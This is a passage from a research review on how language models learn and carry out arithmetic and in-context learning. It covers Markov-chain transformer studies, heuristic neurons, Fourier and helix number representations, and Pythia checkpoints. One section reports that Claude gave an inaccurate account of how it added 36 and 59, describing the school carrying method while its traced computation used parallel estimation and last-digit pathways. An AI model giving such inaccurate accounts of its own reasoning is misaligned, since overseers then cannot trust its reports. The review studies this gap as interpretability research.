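These formulas describe a network's outputs. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) starts instead from the parts of the network that might produce those outputs. A one-layer transformer received 100 labelled items followed by a repeat of one of them, and had to output the repeated item's label. Each item had the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the label or copy it from the prompt.

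In a simplified model of the transformer, the layers of neurons memorize, the attention head copies, and the network adds their logits. The two parts don't share weights, but both reduce the same error, like the pathways in Saxe's gated linear networks. The network therefore learns to copy only if it does so before it has nearly finished memorizing. The full transformer learned to copy when there were more than about 10,000 items. Its layers of neurons could have memorized more than that, so the threshold depended on the speed of memorizing rather than on capacity. The model also predicted that the threshold would grow as prompt length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41.

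Near the threshold, models trained from some random seeds learned to copy early, and most of the others never did. When copying developed, it later faded if weight decay was much stronger on the attention head than on the other layers.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to Markov chains with ten states and looked for the circuit behind each of Park's four algorithms. They cut one connection between parts of the network at a time, by replacing the signal it carried with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found a different circuit in each phase:

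| Phase | First attention layer | How the network reaches its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | Averages over the sequence | Neurons turn the frequencies directly into a prediction |
| Single-state retrieval | Averages over the sequence | Neurons combine the frequencies with the current state to recall a stored chain |
| Pair inference | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed |
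| Pair retrieval | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer averages over all the pairs, and neurons use this average to recall a stored chain |

The pair-inference circuit is a form of induction head. The researchers also showed that the average controls the answer in pair retrieval. When they ran the network on a sequence from one chain but inserted the average from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the second chain.

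All the networks began with single-state inference. With few chains, they moved on to single-state retrieval and then gradually to pair retrieval. With many chains, they switched abruptly to pair inference. With an intermediate number of chains, pair inference appeared abruptly, and pair retrieval later replaced it.

As in grokking, gradual changes caused the abrupt jump. In a reduced version of the transformer, two quantities grew steadily while the loss stayed nearly flat: the first layer's attention to the previous state, and the second layer's tendency to match that state with the current one. Small statistical regularities in the sequences made both grow from the start. The loss fell steeply only once both were large enough for attention to become selective.

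### Two thresholds for two reasons

Gibson and colleagues explain the window's lower and upper edges differently. They attribute the lower edge, at about 94 chains, to which strategy forms first. Pair inference takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer when there are more. Below the edge, the network starts retrieving stored chains before pair inference can form. Close to the edge, the network developed pair inference with some random seeds and never did with others.

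Two interventions support the idea of a race. When the researchers slowed the learning of the pair-inference circuit without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

The upper edge, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on the network's capacity. Beyond it, the network can't store and recall the chains well enough for retrieval to beat pair inference, so generalization should last indefinitely. The researchers extrapolated this limit from the time between the appearance of pair inference and the point when the training loss fell below the best that pair inference can achieve. For K chains, this time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains would make it about four times as long. A separate estimate, based on the share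 of chains the networks memorized, put the limit nearer 5,000.

This explains how Nguyen and Reddy could find that speed decides the outcome while other researchers pointed to capacity. Speed and capacity can both matter, at different numbers of tasks. The exact thresholds depend on the set-up, though. Park and colleagues saw pair inference with just 64 chains in one network, but only with 1,024 or more in a network four times as wide.

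### What a good fit leaves open

A mixture of strategies can fit perfectly even when only one strategy is in use. Suppose someone estimates the chance that a coin lands heads by adding 1 to the number of heads and dividing by the number of flips plus 2. After six heads in eight flips, the estimate is 7/10. A researcher could describe this as 80% "repeat the observed frequency" (0.75) and 20% "always say one half" (0.5), and the same weights would fit every possible set of eight flips exactly. With more flips, the second weight would shrink as if a strategy were fading, even though the person uses the same single calculation throughout.

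In networks trained on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found that the type of circuit that performs pair retrieval can also perform pair inference, if the network is large enough and the training chains are diverse enough. When they forced the second attention layer to average over everything, so that no induction head could form, sufficiently large networks still showed all four phases. A slow shift of weight from pair inference to pair retrieval could therefore mean either that one circuit is replacing another or that the contents of a single circuit are changing.

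The small errors in the fit don't show whether a network blends pair inference and pair retrieval on each sequence or switches between them from one sequence to the next. Park and colleagues report tiny errors, which are largest where one algorithm replaces another. But after 400 states of a training chain, pair inference and pair retrieval make similar predictions, so a network that switched between them would also produce only a small error.

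Averaging probabilities is also a problem because circuits may instead add logits, as they do in Nguyen and Reddy's model. Suppose there are two labels, and a memorizing circuit and a copying circuit each put the correct one ahead by 2 logits. Either circuit alone would give that label a probability of 88%. Together they give it 98%, but any weighted average of their separate probabilities is still 88%. Because the fitted weights must sum to 1, they also can't distinguish accumulation from a receding wave.

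A plateau near one predictor also does not prove that the network contains only that algorithm. In the reduced network studied by Gibson and colleagues, the parts of the pair-inference circuit were already growing while the outputs still matched single-state inference. A network can also match two predictors at once if they are similar enough. With very many chains, the outputs were close to both single-state inference and single-state retrieval, because both algorithms gave all ten states fairly similar probabilities.

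Evidence from inside the network varies in strength. Park and colleagues tried to reconstruct the chains' probabilities from individual neurons. With four training chains, the average error was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for new ones, so the neurons seemed to store the training chains. With 64 chains, where the slow crossover occurred, the errors were 0.11 and 0.13, a much weaker sign of storage. Gibson's experiment is better evidence because inserting averages changed the network's predictions.

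The attention patterns suggest what happened to the older algorithm. In a network with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains, Park and colleagues saw the second layer match states while pair inference dominated, then return to nearly even attention as pair retrieval took over. The first layer continued to attend to the previous state. In the network studied by Singh and colleagues, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same. In both cases, the later strategy kept part of the earlier one's circuit and altered the rest.

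A network with more heads might still have one that can perform pair inference. Park and colleagues suggest disabling pair retrieval to see whether pair inference is present but hidden, though they did not yet know how to do this cleanly.

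## 2023 to 2024: Arithmetic in language models as a collection of partial rules

In the networks trained on Markov chains, each algorithm could make a prediction by itself. Large language models instead seem to solve short arithmetic problems using thousands of neurons that each make some answers a little more likely. A strategy can then consist of many partial rules, which training can add or drop one at a time.

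### Where the model works out the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found where language models do arithmetic but not how they do it. They gave four models, with 2.8 to 7 billion weights, questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" They then used activation patching, copying a component's output from a model's run on one question into its run on another. If this shifts the model's answer towards the first question's answer, the component carries relevant information.

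Suppose that the right answer to the model's question is r, and that the copied output comes from a question whose right answer is r′. The size of the effect is

½ · [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is the probability the model gives an answer before the copying and P\* the probability afterwards. If the copying raises the probability of r′ from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowers that of r from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is ½ · (9 + 3) = 6.

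In all four models, attention carries information about the numbers to the last position in the text, where layers of neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, these later layers accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all layers of neurons, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their share fell to 4.4% when the two questions had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. So the later layers mainly carry information about the result rather than the numbers in the question.

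Training can also make these layers more important. When Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B further on problems with three numbers, the later layers' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy reached about 40%.

### The circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated what the neurons in these layers do. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and described Llama3-8B in most detail. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Each number and each answer was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer without writing out any steps. To find the circuit, they used only problems the model got right.

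Activation patching showed that most attention heads have little effect on the answer. With all the layers of neurons in place, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies the first number, the operator or the second number to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity at that position.

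To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They scored the result by N, the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and calculated

faithfulness = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

N_full is the intact model's score, which is 1 because the model gets these problems right, and N_none is the score when averages replace every component. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average. This doesn't mean the circuit got 96% of the problems right, because it can score that high on a problem it gets wrong. For example, if N_none were 0.5, a faithfulness of 0.96 would correspond to an N of 0.98. If the highest logit were 20, the right answer's logit would be 19.6, so the circuit would give a different answer.

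About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. The sets for the four operations overlap, but nearly half of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

### A rule in a single neuron

Each of these neurons activates more strongly on some problems than on others, and the more strongly it activates, the more it raises the logits of certain numbers. One neuron in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logits of the right answer, 158, and of many wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule of thumb a heuristic, and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

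Other neurons respond to remainders or to patterns of digits. As an invented example of how such rules can combine, suppose four neurons are active on this problem and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 5 in the tens place | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
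| 153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the four rules favours at least 30 wrong answers, but only 158 fits all of them. The frequencies in Nanda's modular-addition network combine in much the same way.

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem. One in layer 16 activates when the second number ends in 8. The output numbers it promotes most include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with the answer. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons often supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

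A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the model has already computed a rough estimate of the result. Neurons in the first layer provide some of the information needed for that estimate, such as whether a number is above 100 or ends in 8. Researchers disagree about how the model gets from this information to an estimate. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a method based on waves, while *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit-by-digit circuits.

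### How many neurons follow a rule

Nikankin and colleagues inspected activation patterns by eye and defined five types of rule: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of results. A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. If a rule fitted k problems, the program took the k problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fitted the rule. An overlap of 60% counted as a match. For rules about the result, the program also considered how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit.

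By this test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule. The strength of this evidence depends on the rule. The rule "the first number is even" fits about half of all addition problems, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50%. A rule that limits the first number to a range of ten values fits fewer than 4% of problems, so a 60% overlap is strong evidence. There were also many rules to try, with 83 possible remainders for each number and for the result.

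A neuron's label can change with the format of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short stories. In the 8-billion-weight model, a core set of neurons was important in all three formats. Nearly all of them matched some rule in every format, except on division, but only 30.6% matched exactly the same types of rule in all three. The labels still overlapped considerably, with an average similarity of 0.75 between two formats, where 1 means identical. A label therefore describes what a neuron tends to do in one format, and the neuron may behave somewhat differently in another.

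### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In one, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched a particular rule, then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that fitted fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on the others.

A larger drop would have been surprising, because each problem fits many rules and the remaining ones still favour the right answer. In the other experiment, the researchers therefore started from a single problem, listed the rules it fitted and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This happened in all four models, though the effect was weaker in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J than in Llama3-70B.

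The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail on problems that fit too few rules, but the 50 failed problems they examined fitted more rules on average than 50 solved ones. The neurons did add slightly less to the right answer's logit on the failed problems. That comparison leaves out how much the neurons added to the logits of wrong answers, which matters just as much in determining the model's answer.

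Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved as code or as a story but not as symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying roughly the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activity came from a run that had already found the answer, the experiment shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not how they compute it.

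### The rules during training

To see how the collection forms, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints of each model. One is from before training, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Nikankin and colleagues used 13 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-weight model, spaced 10,000 steps apart and starting at step 23,000, the earliest at which they found good performance on arithmetic.

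First they checked whether the neurons that matched a rule at the end of training had matched the same rule at earlier checkpoints. The proportion already matching their final rule rose gradually from checkpoint to checkpoint.

They then measured how much these lasting rules contributed during training. At each checkpoint, they compared the faithfulness of a circuit with all the current heuristic neurons to that of a circuit with only the neurons that remained at the end. The lasting neurons accounted for 79% of the full circuit's faithfulness on average. The other rules mattered less, and the researchers describe them as slowly becoming vestigial.

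Finally, they repeated the problem-by-problem ablation at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly solved problems for each operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer, or about 450 across the model's 18 later layers, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic even when fully trained. On problems of this kind, it gets 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the answers in division are 0. Except in division, the ablations therefore describe the minority of problems on which the collection of rules works.

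### Could an earlier mechanism have been missed?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the collection of partial rules emerged steadily "rather than appearing abruptly or replacing other mechanisms". They are more cautious about part of this on their project page, where they call the existence of another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

By step 23,000, however, the model had already been trained on about 48 billion tokens, 16% of its training data. In one of Park's networks, the first strategy had been replaced by that fraction of training, so a study starting there would have missed it. Biderman's collection has 33 checkpoints from before step 23,000. The ablation test is hard to use on them because it needs problems that the model gets right, but researchers could still measure how much each neuron adds to the right answer's logit when the model's final answer is wrong. Nanda used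 restricted loss to detect a hidden circuit in a similar way.

The near-zero accuracy after ablation shows that the rules are necessary, but it doesn't rule out a second mechanism at later checkpoints. Suppose the rules add 6 to the right answer's logit, another mechanism adds 3, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 4. Without the rules, the right answer's logit falls to 3, below the wrong answer's 4, so accuracy is zero even though the other mechanism supplied a third of the right answer's original logit.

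Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their types of rule reflect what people can recognize. None of the types describes a neuron that stores the answer to one particular problem. Such a neuron would also have been unlikely to reach the top 200, because the researchers ranked neurons by average effect across problems. The high faithfulness of the top 200 limits how much such neurons could contribute to the finished models, but the researchers could easily overlook an early stage of memorized answers.

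Evidence that doesn't depend on these categories also points to gradual change. Biderman and colleagues tested how far accuracy depends on how common a number is in the training text. They describe a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, but their figures for multiplication look more gradual. In the 12-billion-weight model, given four worked examples, the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth developed as follows:

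| Training step | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 13,000 | 13 |
| 39,000 | 29 |
| 65,000 | 47 |
| 91,000 | 58 |
| 117,000 | 72 |
| 143,000 | 76 |

Part of the increase comes from better arithmetic, since a model that gets every answer wrong has no gap. But a gap of 76 points is hard to reconcile with a general method that works equally well for every number.

### Turnover among small rules

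Even if the collection as a whole replaced nothing, some of its rules appeared and later disappeared. We can't tell how many from the rising proportion of final rules, because Nikankin and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the final one. Suppose the number of rules stays constant, but 10% of them are replaced every 10,000 steps. Only 28% of the final rules would exist at step 23,000, 53% at step 83,000 and 90% at step 133,000. The model would seem to be settling on its final rules, even though the rate of turnover stayed constant. The proportion would also rise in a model that only added rules.

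The 79% figure suggests slower turnover than this. If all rules contributed equally and 10% were lost per interval, the rules that lasted to the end would account for an average of 54% over the 12 earlier checkpoints. With a 4% loss, they would account for about 78%. The important rules may also have lasted longer than the rest. Tracking rules forward from step 23,000 would help, because all of them should still be present at the end if training only adds rules.

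Some of the apparent turnover may also come from the labelling. A neuron whose overlap with a rule drifts from 62% to 58% drops off the list, although its activity has hardly changed. Naganna and colleagues found that labels changed between formats even though the weights were identical, so a changed label at a later checkpoint does not necessarily mean that the model has lost a rule.

Each strategy in Siegler's waves can produce an answer by itself, but a rule that favours every number from 150 to 180 can't, so the whole collection of rules is better described as one strategy with many parts. The collection seems to grow mostly by adding rules, much as in Saxe's linear networks, where later patterns refine a rough answer from earlier ones. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and Xie, 2024) describes a similar order of learning, in which models first learn easy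 shortcuts that use few digits and later add more complex ones.

Pure accumulation doesn't explain the rules that became vestigial. If their influence rose and then slowly fell, they were small waves within a single strategy. But each rule could also have vanished abruptly at a different time, like the old strategies of the children in Boom's example. To tell which happened, researchers would need to plot each neuron's contribution to the correct answer's logit, using checkpoints much closer together than 10,000 steps.

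## 2024 to 2026: Parallel pathways for addition and the dispute over what they are

Partial rules can also work together in larger pathways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model used two main pathways in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit.

Other researchers describe addition in language models as a set of waves, as the turning of dials, or as separate circuits for each digit. These descriptions are more compatible than they sound, but they don't settle whether a model with several pathways has several strategies or one strategy with several parts.

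### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for Claude's layers of neurons. The substitute has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. The researchers could then trace how these features influenced one another and the answer.

In the first pathway, features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate one for "the sum ends in 5". Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be off by less than 5. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. Neither pathway has to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten. The full trace also contains a pathway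 of intermediate precision, so "two pathways" is a simplification.

The features for pairs such as 6 and 9 work like entries in a memorized addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature is active when the total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the first number x contributes f(x) to this total and the second number y contributes g(y), with the threshold already subtracted. A feature that detects sums of 5 in one step would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both be above zero. But

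[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

so at least one bracket on the right must be above zero too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not sums of 5.

To test the trace, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the real model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. The two pathways are therefore largely separable.

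The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would, which could mean that the model used the 9 twice. But by the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, and it produced 91. Reversal also pushes features to values they don't normally take. The researchers held Claude's attention patterns fixed, so they could not see how attention would have responded. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it sees may be artifacts of its tools.

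### Claude's account of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the question had not prompted a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without explanations to imitate.

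Siegler faced the same problem with children. He compared the children's reports with their solution times and found that the two largely matched. Researchers can't use this check on a transformer, because it runs through the same layers for every token, whether the sum is easy or hard. They have to examine the model's internals or its errors instead.

Children's reports can also be wrong. In Siegler and Stern's experiment, children who took the shortcut often said they had calculated, which they had done on earlier problems. Claude may never have used the school method for sums it answers in one step, so its report is better evidence of what its training text contains than of its earlier strategies. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker for Claude, because it comes from one exchange about one sum, whereas Siegler compared reports and solution times over many trials. Some carrying could also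 have taken place in the part of Claude's computation that the trace missed.

### Waves and dials

A year earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues found a similar division of labour in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then treated its logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 as a curve and split it into waves, or Fourier features.

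Long waves rise and fall slowly, so they favour a broad region around the answer. Short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, favour every number that leaves the same remainder as the answer when divided by the period. For example, if the answer is even, the wave with a period of 2 peaks at every even number.

Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave at a time from what the attention layers, the layers of neurons or both had contributed. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

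| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (periods above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit this explanation. Without long waves from the neurons, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit, while removing short waves from attention led to errors of less than 6.

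Zhou and colleagues also tested models whose internals they could not examine, and every error that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made was a multiple of 10. A correct last digit combined with a poor estimate would produce such errors, but so would forgetting to carry a 1 from the units column, which makes the sum 10 too small. The direction of the errors would help to separate the two explanations, since a poor estimate can also make the sum too large.

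Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three models represent the numbers themselves. They describe each number as a position on a line and on four circles, which together form a helix. As the numbers increase, the position on the circles comes back to the start after every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On each circle, a model could add by turning a dial, as in the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. For 36 + 59, the positions would be:

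| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Possible answers up to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | All odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5, 15, 25 and so on |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The line can rule out 195, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle. The smaller circles help distinguish 95 from 94 and 96, much as the extra frequencies do in Nanda's network.

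To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then inserted a representation of the right one. Inserting the model's own representation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.3 at the most effective layer. Inserting a reconstruction from the helix's line and four circles raised it by 7.2, so the helix contains most of the information the model uses. They also found that GPT-J's middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

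However, they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. Only that step distinguishes turning dials from looking up pairs of digits, because either method could start from the same circles and end with the same answer. They also suggest the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses, partly because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

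The circles can't fully explain how Claude adds either, because some of its important features respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and those numbers don't recur at regular intervals.

### Digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Tanja Baeumel and colleagues propose that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read and write a three-digit number as a single token. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position. A neuron for the units, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both add 7 and 1 in the units place.

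The researchers then copied the activity of one group of neurons from one sum into another. Suppose the model is computing 123 + 456 = 579 and receives the units group's activity from 123 + 562 = 685. If the circuits are separate, it should answer 575, taking only the units digit from the second sum. In Llama 3 8B, copying produced the intended mixture in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in the 70-billion-weight version were about half as high.

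The separation was imperfect. Copying the units group in the smaller model raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed for their circuit. With groups this large, it isn't surprising that copying changed the answer, so the better evidence for separation is that it mostly changed the right digit.

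None of these sums required carrying. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the units activity from 347 + 415, which does require a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The model mostly shifted towards 572 instead of 582, so the units group supplied the new digit but not the carry. Such digit circuits would therefore answer 85 to 36 + 59 unless another part of the model added the missing ten. In Claude, the estimate of the sum's size supplies that ten.

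Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the neurons in Nikankin's "bag of heuristics" may partly be fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 is detecting a 9 in the hundreds place, and one that responds to a remainder of 4 after division by 5 is detecting a final 4 or 9. They found both kinds of neuron in the expected groups, though they call this analysis preliminary. This explanation can't cover every heuristic, because Nikankin's neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits, and a remainder after division by 3 depends on all the digits.

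Models do seem to track carries in some settings. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. At a given position in the answer, the model's internal states were arranged by the sum of the digits in that column and by the carry from the column to the right, which could be 0, 1 or 2. Its errors clustered where its estimate of the carry was off by 1. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication also learned to represent the carry explicitly when the answer format put a space before each digit. It argues that large language models' training data never forced them to learn systematic carrying. Whether a model carries may therefore depend on the length of the numbers and the format of the answer, much as children count on some problems and recall the answer to others.

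### One adder for many kinds of question

If a model used a different method for each format of an arithmetic problem, tests on bare sums would miss some of its strategies. Differences in accuracy alone make it look likely that models do this. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B the same multiplications in three formats, and it got 21% right when they were written as symbols, 48% as short stories and 73% as Python code.

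But the neuron results suggest a single method that works better with some inputs than with others. In each of the three Llama models tested, the answer first became readable at the same layer in all three formats. The most important neurons also overlapped more across formats than the less important ones. Copying the shared neurons' activity between formats, which had repaired nearly all failed additions and subtractions, also corrected 80 to 85% of the 8-billion-weight model's failed multiplications. These tests covered only the later layers, so the model may still use different methods to read the problem.

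Claude also uses its addition features in text that isn't written as arithmetic. One of the features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so predicting the year means adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Months offer a stricter test, because a model could treat them differently from ordinary numbers. Language models represent the months as a circle of 12, so Llama-3.1-8B could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the same with weekdays and hours. They supported this with several interventions:

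- They copied the part of the model's activity that represents the sum from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. The model then tended to answer "February".
- They copied in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary sums. In more than 60% of cases the model gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never answered with a month.
- They removed 28 neurons in layer 18, which is 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept those 28 and removed the layer's other neurons, it was 86%.

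The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as ordinary decimal addition requires, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of the researchers work, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that this is because a model has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing them for related tasks.

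The researchers also set the circles to represent a different sum, and the model's answer changed to match. But they had to make the circles far larger than they naturally are, so Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

### When is a pathway a strategy?

One possible test is whether a pathway can produce a full answer alone. Researchers would neutralize the other pathways and see whether the remaining one still picks out a single answer to each problem, rather than only narrowing the choice. The answer need not be right, since guessing was one of the approaches Siegler counted.

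The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing whether each pathway works as a strategy on its own. With the long waves removed, GPT-2-XL got 5.9% of sums right. Knowing only the last digit and always guessing the most common sum with that ending would get about 4%, so the last-digit pathway doesn't work as a strategy on its own. With only the long waves left, the model got 27.1% right and its misses were probably small, so estimation does work as a crude strategy.

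The kind of estimation pathway that forms part of one network's strategy can be the whole strategy in another. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights. It never developed the short waves, yet it got 94.4% of new sums right by estimating, and many of its errors were off by one.

Nobody has isolated Claude's pathways in this way. The last-digit pathway can't produce an answer alone, because 20 of the possible sums of two numbers below 100 end in 5. The estimation pathway perhaps could, since Claude's answers stayed in the nineties when the researchers disrupted the features for the final digit of either number. The two pathways are best counted as parts of one strategy, with estimation as a possible fallback. The digit circuits can't produce an answer alone either, because each supplies only one digit of a three-digit answer.

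Kantamneni and Tegmark's test can't yet show whether models use the Clock alongside a separate set of rules. Removing the helix from a number's representation reduced performance about as much as removing the whole representation. This result doesn't rule out a second method, because both methods would read the number from the helix, and removing it would disable both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to block the step that performs the Clock's rotation, which they have not found.

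Failing the test is also weaker evidence than passing it when researchers compare only accuracy, because a pathway can raise the logit of the right number without raising it enough to determine the answer.

Llama's addition neurons can carry out a complete strategy or only one step of it, depending on the question. For "6 + 8 =", adding produces the full answer. For the month six months after August, adding produces 14, which the model still has to convert to February. When Llama got such questions wrong, the researchers could often recover the right sum. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for instance, it computed 30 but failed to convert 30 to June. Adding and converting are therefore two steps of one strategy for these questions. Similarly, a child who solves 6 + 9 as 6 + 10 − 1 may recall 6 + 10 from memory, which would be a complete strategy if the problem were 6 + 10.

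Claude's two pathways should therefore be plotted as one curve on a graph of strategy shares. If a model learned to estimate first and to find the last digit later, separate curves would make it look as if the model had added a second strategy, when it had only refined one. These studies of Claude and Llama examined the models only after training, so they don't show which pathway developed first.

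## 2024 to 2026: Following circuits through the checkpoints of language models

To find out which mechanism developed first, researchers need a model's intermediate versions, or checkpoints, which companies seldom release. The Pythia models have public checkpoints, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and learned from the same 300 billion tokens. Researchers can work out a mechanism in a finished model, then look for it earlier in training or in models of other sizes. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public checkpoints. However, the large-model studies described here all use Pythia, so their results may partly reflect Pythia's data and design.

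### The same algorithm with different heads

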